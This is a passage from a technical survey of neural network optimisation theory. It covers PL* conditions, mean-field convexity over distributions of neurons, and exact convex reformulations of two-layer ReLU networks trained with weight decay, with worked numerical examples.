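up to logarithmic factors, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue at the start and R is the radius of the ball. With three hidden layers, R²⁰ replaces R⁸, so doubling the radius multiplies the required width by about a million. The ball has to cover the whole training path, which tends to get longer with more examples, so the requirement grows faster with n than the formula suggests.

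Later papers build on the local condition. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) uses it to study noisy descent in wide networks over a limited time. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) derives it for finite-width networks, but assumes the kernel is stable in the relevant region.

### More data than weights

When the n constraints outnumber the N weights, the n × n kernel has rank at most N, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero everywhere. PL* can then hold for some targets but not for all. It can fail even when a perfect fit exists, as it does for the student networks that Safran and colleagues study, where the loss averages over infinitely many inputs.

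Suppose two student neurons share a teacher neuron, and they move a small distance ε in opposite directions perpendicular to it. The output changes only on inputs close to the boundary where these neurons switch on. Those inputs make up a fraction of about ε of the total, and the error on them is also about ε. The loss averages the squared error, so it is of order ε³. The gradient averages the error multiplied by the input, so it is of order ε² and its square is of order ε⁴. The squared gradient shrinks faster than the loss, so no positive μ works near the minimum.

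Such directions are unusual because the movements of the sharing neurons must cancel. Safran and colleagues show that the loss curves upwards away from the minimum in most directions. They also prove that descent with small random perturbations converges for functions of this kind if the property holds in a full neighbourhood. They conjecture that it does for the student networks, and numerical tests support this.

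For networks that can't fit their data, Liu and colleagues require the inequality only where the loss is at least some level ε. The same proof then shows that the loss falls exponentially until it reaches ε, and below that the landscape can have any shape. ε must be above the lowest loss the network can reach, since the gradient is zero at the minimum. They conjecture that large models trained on huge datasets satisfy this weaker condition until training stops, but they don't test this conjecture.

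### Later substitutes for convexity

In *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) tested these conditions in real training. They trained a three-layer LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and estimated that any PL constant would have to be between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. With a step size of 1, the condition would then guarantee only that the loss halves every 7 to 70 million steps, but real training is much faster. The worst point on the training path determines the constant, so the condition may hold along the path, but it explains little about the speed of training.

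The second measurement is direct evidence against convexity. If a loss is convex, the downhill direction at any point leads at least partly towards every point of lower loss. Early in the LSTM's training, the downhill direction led partly away from the final weights.

Islamov and colleagues propose a condition that allows saddles and spurious minima. Write Lᵢ for the loss on example i and w* for the global minimum closest to w. They require constants α > β > 0 such that, for every example,

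∇Lᵢ(w)·(w − w*) ≥ α(Lᵢ(w) − Lᵢ(w*)) − β(Lᵢ(w) − min Lᵢ).

The β term allows the gradient on an example to point the wrong way. Islamov and colleagues prove that the condition holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, logistic loss and a weight penalty, at any width and in any bounded region that contains the global minima. Because of the β term, stochastic gradient descent is only guaranteed to come within a certain distance of the lowest loss, proportional to β and to the average of Lᵢ(w*) − min Lᵢ, which measures how much the examples conflict.

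If the network can fit every example at once, the two terms on the right merge into (α − β)(Lᵢ(w) − min Lᵢ), and the condition rules out spurious minima. It can therefore allow them only when the examples conflict.

They found constants that worked along the training paths of many networks, including language models with 70 and 160 million weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because raising α and β by the same amount relaxes the requirement on every example whose loss at w* is above its own minimum. If every example's loss at w* is above its minimum, some pair of constants will work on any finite path. The size of the smallest workable constants is more informative. In fully connected and convolutional networks, it first rose with width and then fell.

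*Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* instead widens the definition of convexity. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes, and the wider definition lets a function fall below them by up to a fixed allowance. At a critical point the tangent plane is level, so the loss there exceeds the global minimum by at most the allowance. In the one-neuron example, the saddle's loss is ½ above the minimum, so the allowance must be at least ½. According to the paper, deep networks typically need a large allowance, which makes the guarantee too weak to explain their training.

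It therefore uses the gradient on each example separately. For squared error, the loss on an example is at most that example's squared gradient norm divided by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel for that example alone. Small gradients on every example then mean a small loss, as long as λᵢ isn't too small. However, gradient descent follows the sum of these gradients, which can be zero when the individual ones are not. At the sigmoid network's spurious minimum, for example, the three gradients cancel. With a single output, the bound is also an identity that follows from the chain rule, so it holds whether or not training succeeds.

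### How much of the disagreement is about words

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's sentence about guaranteed convexity is a passing remark on other researchers' work, and they give no reference for it. Later in the paper they write that minimising the loss over the weights is presumably a non-convex problem, typically with local minimisers. They instead use the convexity of the loss as a function of the distribution of neurons.

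The claim that a wide network's loss is convex is false if taken literally, as a claim about the weights. The linear network with one constraint has negative curvature near its solutions at every width. But convexity can be a very good approximation over short distances. Halfway between two solutions that are 2 apart, the loss is at most 1/(8m), where m is the width. That is 0.125 for one neuron and 0.0000125 for 10,000, compared with a starting loss of about ½. If the solutions are 200 apart, the loss halfway between them can reach 1,250 even with 10,000 neurons.

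There is also a substantive disagreement about which property explains successful training. Approximate convexity relies on the network staying close to its linear model, but PL* doesn't. In the one-neuron network, descent from (1, 0) more than doubles the tangent kernel, so the linear model fails. But a² − b² stays at 1, so the kernel a² + b² never drops below 1. PL* therefore holds along the whole path with μ = 1, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2t).

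## Convexity over the distribution of neurons

A network's output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons in a hidden layer, so with one hidden layer it depends only on which neurons the network contains and in what proportions. The loss is convex in those proportions, although it isn't convex in the weights. In 2018 four groups used this fact to analyse very wide networks whose neurons move a long way during training, which the linearised regime doesn't allow.

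### Mixing networks instead of averaging weights

Write θ for all the weights of one neuron, including its output weight, and ψ(x; θ) for what the neuron contributes on the input x. If the network averages its neurons, its output is

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ ψ(x; θᵢ) = ∫ ψ(x; θ) ρ(dθ),

where ρ is the distribution that gives each of the m neurons a share of 1/m. The integral also makes sense for a continuous ρ, which describes an infinitely wide network.

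The output is linear in ρ. Suppose two networks have distributions ρ and ρ′ and outputs f and f′. A network that takes a fraction 1 − t of its neurons from ρ and a fraction t from ρ′ has the output (1 − t)f + tf′. The usual losses are convex in the output, so the mixed network's loss is at most (1 − t)L(ρ) + tL(ρ′), which means the loss is convex in ρ.

A simple example is the network f = (1/m) Σ aᵢbᵢ with target 1 and loss ½(f − 1)². A single neuron fits when ab = 1, which is a curve in the weights. The neurons (a, b) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit, but averaging their weights gives a neuron with a loss of 0.158. Putting both neurons in one network gives an output of ½(1 + 1) = 1, so the loss stays at zero. A distribution of neurons fits whenever its average of ab is 1. This condition is linear in the distribution, so any mixture of distributions that fit also fits.

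However, an equal mixture of two networks with m neurons each generally has 2m neurons. The problem therefore becomes convex only when ρ can be any distribution, which means unlimited width.

The idea is much older than 2018. *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks* (Bach, 2022) cites a 2006 paper by Bengio and colleagues and a 2017 paper by Bach. Bengio and colleagues used the term "convex neural networks", according to *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity* (Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari, 2019).

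A convex problem can still be hard when the unknown is a whole distribution. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, discuss a method that adds the most useful neuron at each step. It is guaranteed to approach the lowest loss, but finding that neuron is NP-hard for activations such as ReLU. Another method fixes neurons on a fine grid and trains only their output weights, which is an ordinary convex problem, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Gradient descent on all the weights avoids both problems by moving the neurons to where they are useful, but it loses the guarantee that comes with convexity.

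### Neurons as interacting particles

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden treat the neurons as particles and write the squared loss as

L = C − (1/m) Σᵢ F(θᵢ) + (1/(2m²)) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ).

The three parts are C = ½E[y²], F(θ) = E[y ψ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[ψ(x; θ)ψ(x; θ′)], where E is the average over examples. The potential F pulls each neuron's weights towards values that make its output correlate with the target. The interaction U pushes apart neurons with similar outputs. In the example, F is ab and U is ab·a′b′, so the formula correctly gives ½ − f + ½f².

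For a general distribution, integrals over ρ replace the sums. Along the mixture from ρ to ρ′, the second derivative of the loss is the double integral of U against ρ′ − ρ. This equals E[(f′ − f)²], which is never negative. An interaction with this property is called positive semi-definite, and it makes the loss convex in ρ.

Gradient descent moves every neuron downhill on the function

Ψ(θ) = −F(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′) = E[(f(x) − y) ψ(x; θ)].

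Ψ is a landscape over the weights of a single neuron. All the neurons share it, and it changes as they move. It is lowest where adding neurons would reduce the loss fastest. Each neuron's contribution to the output is scaled by 1/m, so its gradient shrinks as the network widens, and the step size has to grow in proportion to m.

At infinite width the neurons form a continuous density that flows down this landscape:

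∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ).

This equation describes the mean-field limit, in which neurons move a distance that doesn't shrink with width. If the weights in the example start as standard normal numbers, a typical weight changes by about 0.47 by the time the output reaches 1. The tangent kernel, multiplied by m to match the larger steps, rises from 2 to 2.83. Both changes are nearly the same at any large width, whereas in the linearised regime they shrink towards zero as the network widens.

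### Why convexity is not enough

Moving from one distribution to another by mixing removes neurons in one place and creates them in another, and gradient descent can do neither. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to a gas. While the gas occupies two separate regions, the amount in each stays the same, because no particle can jump the gap.

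Gradient descent still follows the steepest descent, but only if we measure the distance between two distributions by how far the neurons must move to turn one into the other. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein distance, and the motion a Wasserstein gradient flow. On a straight path for this distance, every neuron moves in a straight line to its final position. Suppose all the neurons in a network of any width move along such a path from (2, ½) to (½, 2). Halfway, they are at (1.25, 1.25), and the loss is 0.158. So even at infinite width, the loss isn't convex along the paths that matter for gradient descent.

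Gradient descent can therefore stop without reaching a global minimum. It stops when Ψ is level at every neuron in the network, but a global minimum also requires Ψ to be no lower anywhere else. If every neuron in the example starts at (0, 0), then Ψ is −ab, which is level at the origin, so the neurons stay there and the loss stays at ½. Neurons with a positive ab would lower the loss, but the network has none.

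The same problem affects the sigmoid network that has a spurious minimum at every width. All its neurons have incoming weight 0 and offset −1. Adding a neuron with incoming weight 1 and offset 1 would lower the loss at a rate of about 0.027 per unit of output weight. No existing neuron has a downhill path to those values, so convexity in the distribution doesn't help the network escape the minimum.

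Mei and colleagues constructed an example in which training can fail from ordinary random weights. The task is to tell apart two clouds of points in 320 dimensions that have the same centre but different spreads. The network has 800 neurons without offsets or output weights, and its activation first dips and then rises. The researchers ran stochastic gradient descent twice, starting from weight vectors of length about 0.1 and then about 0.4. One run reached a low loss, but the other settled at a high one. The equation for infinite width predicted both outcomes, so more neurons would not have prevented the failure.

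Mei and colleagues prove that if the activation never decreases and the dimension is high enough, training on this task gets close to the lowest loss from a broad class of random starts. The number of neurons must be at least proportional to the dimension. The number of examples needed is also proportional to the dimension and doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

### Spread-out starts and neurons that can grow

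Chizat and Bach found general conditions under which the flow can't stop before reaching a global minimum. One condition is homogeneity, meaning that scaling a neuron's weights scales its contribution by a fixed power. For example, doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron quadruples its contribution. A sigmoid neuron's contribution scales this way only with its output weight, and a version of their result covers that case too.

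Homogeneity makes up for the fact that training cannot create neurons. A neuron with tiny weights contributes almost nothing, so increasing those weights has nearly the same effect as adding a new neuron.

The other condition is that the neurons start spread out. For ReLU, covering a whole sphere of directions is enough, which requires infinitely many neurons. A continuous flow can stretch or squeeze this sphere of neurons but can't tear a hole in it, so neurons still point in every direction at every later time.

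If the distribution settled somewhere other than a global minimum, Ψ would be negative in some direction. Ψ would fall along that direction in proportion to the square of a neuron's length, so a neuron pointing that way would grow exponentially. This contradicts the assumption that the distribution had settled.

The same thing happens in the example. While the output is below 1, a + b grows for each neuron and a − b shrinks, so neurons turn towards the useful direction a = b and get longer until the network fits. Training fails only if every neuron starts exactly on the line a = −b, in which case they all shrink to the origin.

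The theorem depends on a large assumption, that the flow converges. If it does, it converges to a global minimum. Chizat and Bach couldn't rule out a flow that never converges, though they consider this unlikely in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover standard ReLU networks, because the kink in the activation makes the flow ill-defined. Chizat and Bach can treat a version that replaces each incoming weight with its signed square and fixes the sign of each neuron's output, and this version can represent the same functions.

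### Adding noise

Noise can also close the gap. Mei and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent with a little noise added to every weight at each step and a penalty on large weights. In the infinite-width limit, the noise spreads the neurons out, so every region of weight space always contains some of them. Researchers now call this process mean-field Langevin dynamics.

With R for the mean squared error, the quantity that decreases is a free energy,

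½R(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ ‖θ‖² ρ(dθ) − (1/β) × (entropy of ρ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and 1/β the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. The entropy is larger for more spread-out distributions. Like the loss, the free energy is convex in ρ. At a stationary point, Ψ plus the penalty plus (1/β) log ρ has to be level wherever there are neurons. Since there are neurons everywhere, it is constant everywhere, and that is exactly the condition for a global minimum of the free energy. Mei and colleagues prove that the flow always converges to this minimum, without assuming homogeneity.

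The noise also keeps the network from fitting perfectly. If each neuron has D weights, the loss at the minimum can exceed the best possible loss by an amount of order D/β, so keeping this excess small requires a lower temperature when D is larger. The time to reach the minimum may grow exponentially with D, but it doesn't depend on the number of neurons. In a p-spin glass, by contrast, the time for noise to carry the system below the threshold grows exponentially with the total number of variables.

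Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden analyse weaker noise, whose temperature falls as 1/m. The limiting network then fits the target exactly, but convergence may take longer as the width increases. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that Nitanda and colleagues obtained explicit convergence rates for noise of fixed strength in 2022.

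### The error at finite width

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also asked how closely a network with m neurons follows the limit. They derived a law of large numbers: as m grows, the output during training approaches a fixed path that doesn't depend on the random draw of the starting weights. Along this path, the errors obey the same equation as in the linearised regime, except that the tangent kernel is an average over the current neurons and changes as they move. If the distribution of neurons converges, the output converges to the target. As in Chizat and Bach's theorem, the distribution is assumed to converge, since the parameters of some neurons might grow without bound.

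A central limit theorem implies that, at any fixed time, the output differs from its limiting path by an amount of order 1/√m, because the starting neurons are a random sample. If the neurons still cover the whole range of incoming weights at the end, these deviations shrink further, to roughly 1/m. In the example they disappear. A network with 10,000 neurons typically starts with an output about 0.01 away from zero but ends at exactly 1.

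With random batches, the deviations shrink to this level only if the batch size grows in proportion to m². Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden describe all these derivations as formal arguments and leave rigorous proofs to later work.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden tested the predictions on an intentionally difficult target, the energy of the spherical 3-spin model. The network receives a point on the sphere and has to output its energy. The glassy function here is the target, not the training loss, and they explicitly set aside any analogy between the two.

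In 10 and 25 dimensions, they trained networks of sigmoid neurons for two million steps, drawing new points at every step. They then trained for another 200,000 steps with a larger batch, which for 256 neurons meant going from 51 points to 2,621. The final loss fell roughly as 1/m. In 25 dimensions, 1,024 neurons reproduced the main features of the energy along circles through the sphere, whereas a grid with two points per dimension would have more than 33 million points. In 5 dimensions, networks of Gaussian bumps did better, and their loss fell faster than 1/m.

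These results only partly confirm the theory. An output error of order 1/m would make the squared loss fall as 1/m², but in 10 and 25 dimensions the loss fell only as 1/m, the rate for a random sample of neurons without any later improvement. The signed error averaged over points with positive energy did fall as 1/m, as the stronger prediction requires.

Convexity in the distribution of neurons doesn't rule out plateaus in the loss during training. Mei and colleagues saw long flat stretches when they trained a ReLU network with 800 neurons, and the mean-field equations predicted them. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden saw no plateaus when they trained their network, and they took this as a sign that it was descending a quadratic landscape.

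### A loss that is convex for moving neurons

Wasserstein flows converge quickly if the loss is convex along the paths on which neurons travel straight to their destinations, a property called displacement convexity. The example above doesn't have this property, but Javanmard and colleagues found a network that nearly does.

Each neuron in their network is a bump of width δ, and training moves only the centres of the bumps. The target is a strongly concave function g on a bounded convex region, so its graph is a dome. When the bumps are very narrow, the network's output at a point is simply the density of centres there, and the loss becomes proportional to

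∫ (g(x) − ρ(x))² dx.

Expanding the square gives a constant and two terms that depend on ρ. The first, −2∫gρ, is −2 times the average of g over the neurons. Since −g is convex, this term is convex when the neurons move in straight lines. The second, ∫ρ², penalises crowding and is displacement convex by a known result in optimal transport.

If g is concave with strength α, the loss at time t is at most e^(−2αt) times its starting value, in any dimension. With α = 1, it falls below 0.25% of its starting value by t = 3. Javanmard and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on a finite network follows this rate up to an error that vanishes as the number of neurons grows and the step size and bump width shrink, in a suitable order. They expect the finite network's loss to have many local minima that gradient descent avoids.

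This result depends on its special assumptions, since the loss isn't displacement convex at any fixed bump width and nothing similar holds for ReLU networks in general. The theory also gives no usable bound on the error for networks of finite width, though the predicted rate agreed closely with simulations at moderate widths.

### Deep networks

With several hidden layers, the output isn't linear in the distributions of neurons, because each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Gu, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in *How to Characterize The Landscape of Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks* by describing a neuron by its features instead of its weights. A neuron's features are the inputs to its activation function on all the training examples.

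The training problem is non-convex in the weights, but it becomes convex when the number of neurons in every layer goes to infinity and each weight is multiplied by the densities of the neurons at both ends. In these new variables, the features of one layer are linear in the quantities that connect it to the layer before. The penalty on large weights also becomes convex. For an output weight u at density p, the penalty u²p becomes (up)²/p, which is convex in up and p together because p is positive.

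Gu and colleagues support this description with an experiment they call grafting. They join the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another that started from different random weights, and retrain only the layer at the join. They conclude that the two networks' features are nearly the same throughout training, although their weights are very different. This suggests that features are a good way to describe training, but two networks could learn the same features even on a non-convex landscape. Gu and colleagues' argument that gradient descent finds a solution of the convex problem also needs extra conditions.

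Simply averaging over the neurons in every layer creates another difficulty, because it shrinks the signal from random starting weights. An average of m independent contributions with mean zero has a size of about 1/√m, so with 10,000 neurons per layer, the signal shrinks about a hundredfold at each averaging. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and Pham (2020) and by Fang and colleagues (2021), which found that features and gradients vanish in the infinite-width limit for networks with more than four layers. Training then starts at a stationary point and can't make progress.

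The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, avoids this by scaling the layers differently. The hidden weights start with size about 1/√m, which preserves the signal, and the output weights with size about 1/m. µP also sets the step sizes so that every layer's features change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width m grows.

Chen and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks of any depth under µP, the features of different training examples remain linearly independent throughout training. If training converges, it therefore ends at a global minimum. Each update to the output weights is a sum of the last layer's features, one term per example, weighted by the error on that example. If the updates stop, this sum is zero, and because the features are linearly independent, every error must be zero.

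This argument is close to the one for a finite layer as wide as the dataset, and it doesn't use convexity. The theorem covers smooth activations such as tanh, but not ReLU. It gives no rate and, like Chizat and Bach's theorem, assumes convergence.

The experiments used networks with three hidden layers of up to 4,096 neurons, trained on 10 images from CIFAR-10. Under µP, the features changed substantially and stayed diverse. The features collapsed as width grew when every layer averaged its inputs. They barely changed under the standard and tangent-kernel scalings. With tanh, however, feature diversity gradually fell as width grew, even under µP. Features can be linearly independent and still be so similar that training is very slow.

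### How wide is wide enough

When m is large, the best network with m neurons is nearly as good as the best distribution. If we draw m neurons at random from an optimal distribution, their average output varies around that distribution's output with a variance of order 1/m, so some network with m neurons has a loss within order 1/m of the optimum. Mei and colleagues prove a bound of this form, which guarantees that a good network exists but not that training finds it.

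Their bound for training is much weaker. Up to constants and logarithms, and for small enough steps, the gap between the loss of a network with m neurons and its infinite-width limit during a training time T is at most about

e^(CT) √(D/m),

where D is the number of weights per neuron and C depends on the problem. Suppose C is 1 and D is 100. To guarantee a gap below 0.1, about 74,000 neurons are enough for T = 1, but for T = 10 the bound requires about 5 trillion. Mei and colleagues don't expect to improve the exponential in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics, in which small differences between networks grow.

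The guarantee for noisy training can be even worse, because the required width grows exponentially with the training time, which may itself grow exponentially with D. In a 2022 lecture, Bach describes the convergence theory for noiseless descent as "only qualitative" and lists its dependence on width and time as an open problem.

Small experiments are more encouraging. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks to match a teacher with four neurons. A network with 5 neurons failed, while networks with 10 and 100 succeeded. On several other synthetic problems, the networks also needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution. But when the teacher is larger, networks with one more neuron than the teacher can still often get trapped, so a width that works for a small problem may not be enough for a bigger one.

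## Exact convex reformulations of two-layer ReLU networks

Convexity in the distribution of neurons requires unlimited width, as did the earlier convex networks of Bengio and colleagues and of Bach. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gave an exact convex form of the training problem for finite networks. The result applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, often called two-layer networks because they have two layers of weights, when they are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

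### From neurons to a convex program

Suppose neuron j has incoming weights uⱼ and output weight cⱼ. The offset counts as one more incoming weight, on an extra input that always equals 1. Training minimises

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + cⱼ²),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

On n training examples, a neuron with input weights u produces a pattern of n on–off values. The signs of u·x₁, …, u·xₙ determine this pattern, so the possible values of u divide into P regions, one per pattern. Each region is convex because linear inequalities define it. Within a region the pattern is fixed, so the neuron's outputs are linear in u.

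The output still contains the product of c and u, which can be removed using weight decay. Scaling u up and c down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, and the penalty (λ/2)(‖u‖² + c²) is lowest when ‖u‖ = |c|, where it equals λ‖u‖|c|. A single vector v = |c|u can therefore replace both weights. Its contribution to the output is linear in v, and its penalty is λ‖v‖.

Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of c can also merge. The sum of their vectors gives the same output on the training data and is no longer than the two lengths combined. So each pattern S needs only one vector v_S for positive output weights and one vector w_S for negative ones. The problem becomes

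minimise ½ Σᵢ (Σ_S (v_S − w_S)·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σ_S (‖v_S‖ + ‖w_S‖),

where the inner sum includes only the patterns that are on for example i, and each vector must stay in its pattern's region. This is a convex program, since it adds norms to the square of a linear function and all its constraints are linear.

Statisticians call the last term a group penalty. Because the lengths aren't squared, a vector stays at exactly zero unless lengthening it would reduce the error at a rate greater than λ, so most of them end up at zero.

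Every network gives a feasible point of the convex program with an equal or lower objective value, and every feasible point with k non-zero vectors gives a network of k neurons with the same objective value. The two minima are therefore equal once the network has at least m* neurons, where m* is the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any optimal solution of the program. m* is at most n, the number of training examples, because the outputs of more than n non-zero vectors on those examples would be linearly dependent, and rescaling the vectors could remove one without changing the fit or raising the penalty.

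For a narrower network, the reformulation would have to limit the number of non-zero vectors, and that constraint isn't convex. The original loss isn't convex in the weights at any width, because the map from weights to v is non-linear.

### Three points on a line

Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, and let λ be 0.1. A neuron with incoming weight u and offset h switches at most once along the line, so it can produce six of the eight conceivable patterns:

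| Pattern on −1, 0, 1 | Region | Output on −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | h ≤ −\|u\| | 0, 0, 0 |
| off, off, on | −u ≤ h ≤ 0 | 0, 0, u + h |
| off, on, on | 0 ≤ h ≤ u | 0, h, u + h |
| on, on, on | h ≥ \|u\| | h − u, h, h + u |
| on, on, off | 0 ≤ h ≤ −u | h − u, h, 0 |
| on, off, off | u ≤ h ≤ 0 | h − u, 0, 0 |

The program has two vectors per pattern and two numbers per vector, so 24 unknowns. It minimises

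½(f(−1) − 1)² + ½f(0)² + ½(f(1) − 1)² + 0.1 × (total length of the vectors),

where f adds up the outputs in the table, with a minus sign for each w. In the solution, only three vectors are non-zero. To turn a vector of length ℓ back into a neuron, divide it by √ℓ and use √ℓ as the output weight:

| Pattern | Vector (u, h) | Incoming weight and offset of the neuron | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
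| on, on, on | (0, 0.1) | 0 and 0.316 | 0.316 |
| off, on, on | (0.8, 0) | 0.894 and 0 | 0.894 |
| on, on, off | (−0.8, 0) | −0.894 and 0 | 0.894 |

The network outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and its cost is 0.015 + 0.17 = 0.185. (The last two neurons receive exactly zero at x = 0, so they could equally be listed as off there.)

Because the problem is convex, we can confirm that this is the global minimum by checking that no small change improves it. The network is 0.1 too low at the outer points and 0.1 too high in the middle, so adding a short vector with output f(x) reduces the error at a rate of 0.1[f(−1) − f(0) + f(1)]. From the first table, the expression in brackets is h when the neuron is on everywhere and u for "off, on, on". For a vector of length 1, it is between 0 and 1 for every pattern. The reduction in error therefore can't exceed the penalty of 0.1, and a negative output weight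 doesn't reduce the error at all. For the three directions in use, the reduction equals the penalty, so shrinking those vectors doesn't help either.

### The number of patterns

Pilanci and Ergen give the bound

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), for k from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is a binomial coefficient and r is the rank of the data, the number of linearly independent directions in the inputs. The example has n = 3 and r = 2, counting the constant input, and the bound gives exactly 6. For 1,000 examples, the rank makes an enormous difference:

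| Rank | Patterns, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 1 million |
| 10 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

For a fixed rank, the time needed to solve the program is polynomial in n. Earlier exact methods searched over the patterns of all neurons jointly. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) emphasises that the new program lists only the patterns of a single neuron. In the example, ten neurons have about 60 million joint patterns, but the program lists only six.

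The computation required still grows exponentially with the rank, and Pilanci and Ergen note that this is unavoidable unless P = NP, even for two neurons. They point out that convolutional networks have low rank because their filters are small, but a 3 × 3 filter still gives rank 9, which allows about 5 × 10¹⁹ patterns on 1,000 image patches. For most real data the program is too large to write down, so it is more useful as a description of the landscape than as a training method.

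In practice, researchers solve the program for a sample of patterns. Pilanci and Ergen did this for 106 photographs and a network of 12 neurons. The version that reached the lowest objective value took some of its patterns from a network already trained by stochastic gradient descent. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) also samples patterns to train on human preferences, and cites a result that sampling preserves the optimum under mild conditions. The sample must include the patterns needed to reach that optimum. In the three-point example, leaving out the pattern "on, on, on" raises the minimum from 0.1850 to 0.1853.

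### Stationary points and optimal networks

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that this restricted program also describes where training can stop. Any stationary point of the network's loss, including any local minimum, is a global optimum of the program limited to the patterns that its neurons use. (They count an input of exactly zero as a separate state, alongside on and off.)

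For the three points, a two-neuron network with vectors of about (0.853, 0.047) and (−0.853, 0.047) attains the restricted minimum of 0.1853. Adding a third neuron at zero puts the network at a saddle, where growing that neuron in the missing pattern lowers the objective. The single ReLU neuron with input and target 1 fails more completely if it starts switched off, because weight decay then shrinks both its weights to zero.

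Pilanci and Ergen's theorem constructs one optimal network. Wang and colleagues showed that every optimal network comes from a solution of the convex program by reordering neurons or splitting them into scaled copies, which changes neither the output nor the penalty. In their example with three two-dimensional data points, the program's solution has a single non-zero vector, which corresponds to one neuron. When they trained two five-neuron networks on these points by gradient descent, the neurons in both ended up as split copies of that optimal neuron.

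### Critical widths

A straight line of solutions connects any two solutions of the convex program. A network with m neurons can represent only the solutions with at most m non-zero vectors, and these may form separate pieces. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) shows how the pieces join as m grows.

For a strictly convex loss such as squared error, all solutions have the same outputs on the training data. Each pattern's vector also has a fixed direction, so solutions differ only in the vectors' lengths. A solution is irreducible if the outputs of its non-zero vectors on the training data are linearly independent. The critical widths m* and M* are the smallest and largest numbers of non-zero vectors in an irreducible solution.

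| Width | Set of optimal networks |
|---|---|
| m* | finitely many isolated networks |
| m* + 1 or more | some optimal networks are connected by a path |
| M* | at least one network is still isolated |
| M* + 1 or more | no isolated networks, and all orderings of the same neurons are connected |
| the smaller of m* + M* and n + 1, or more | one connected set |

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, −√3 and √3, that both have target 1, and λ = 0.1. One neuron is enough to reach the optimum, and the optimal function is then the constant 0.95. With two neurons, splitting the constant function's neuron gives a continuous family of optimal networks. A trough that equals 0.95 at both data points but 0.475 in the middle also becomes optimal. The two networks that compute it, one for each ordering of the neurons, are isolated. With three neurons, the constant can deform into the trough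 without increasing the objective.

In the example with three points, the convex program has essentially one solution, so m* and M* are both 3. At width 3, there are six isolated optimal networks, one for each ordering of the neurons. At width 4, they all belong to one connected set.

Kim and colleagues also prove that if the width is at least n + 1, there is a path from any network to any optimal one along which the training objective never increases. Similar theorems already existed for wide networks without weight decay, but their proofs rely on changing the incoming weights of a neuron whose output weight is zero, which leaves the objective unchanged only if there is no penalty on weights.

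In *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, Eshima and Yamada (2026) solve the case of one-dimensional inputs without offsets, where only the sign of u matters. When the width m is large enough, the set of optimal weights has dimension 2m − 2 without weight decay and m − 2 with it. Weight decay removes m dimensions because it fixes the balance between each neuron's two weights, but it has little effect on connectivity.

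They also show that weight decay can be too strong for a wide network whose output is divided by a power of its width. If the penalty shrinks more slowly than the output scale as the network widens, the global minimum eventually has all weights at zero. In their experiments with too strong a penalty, stochastic gradient descent collapsed to zero but Adam didn't, even though zero was the global minimum in both cases. They don't explain the difference.

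### Connected optima and failed training

Training can get stuck even when a downhill or level path to the optimum exists. Pilanci and Ergen trained networks of widths 8, 15 and 50 on five points on a line, with ten runs at each width. Some runs got stuck at the smaller widths, and more reached the optimum as the width grew. A path existed in every case, because even a width of 8 is above n + 1 = 6. Kim and colleagues also saw gradient descent get stuck on their two-point example, at widths of 3 and 5.

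In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) divide the loss landscape into regions where each neuron's activation pattern and sign are fixed. They show that for n inputs in d dimensions, a width of about min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for nearly all regions to contain a global minimum and no spurious local minima. If the inputs are orthogonal, this width is also necessary, which means about a million neurons for 20 inputs.

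The proof relies on the convex program, which gives an optimal network with at most n + 1 neurons. A region has no spurious minima if it contains neurons with all the activation patterns that this network uses, and a random region is likely to have them only when the number of neurons exceeds the number of possible patterns. Without weight decay, far more networks are optimal, so a width of about n/d is enough to make regions with spurious minima rare.

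Boursier and colleagues count all regions equally, although some are much larger than others. They also show that training from small weights can end at a spurious minimum even when nearly all regions contain none.

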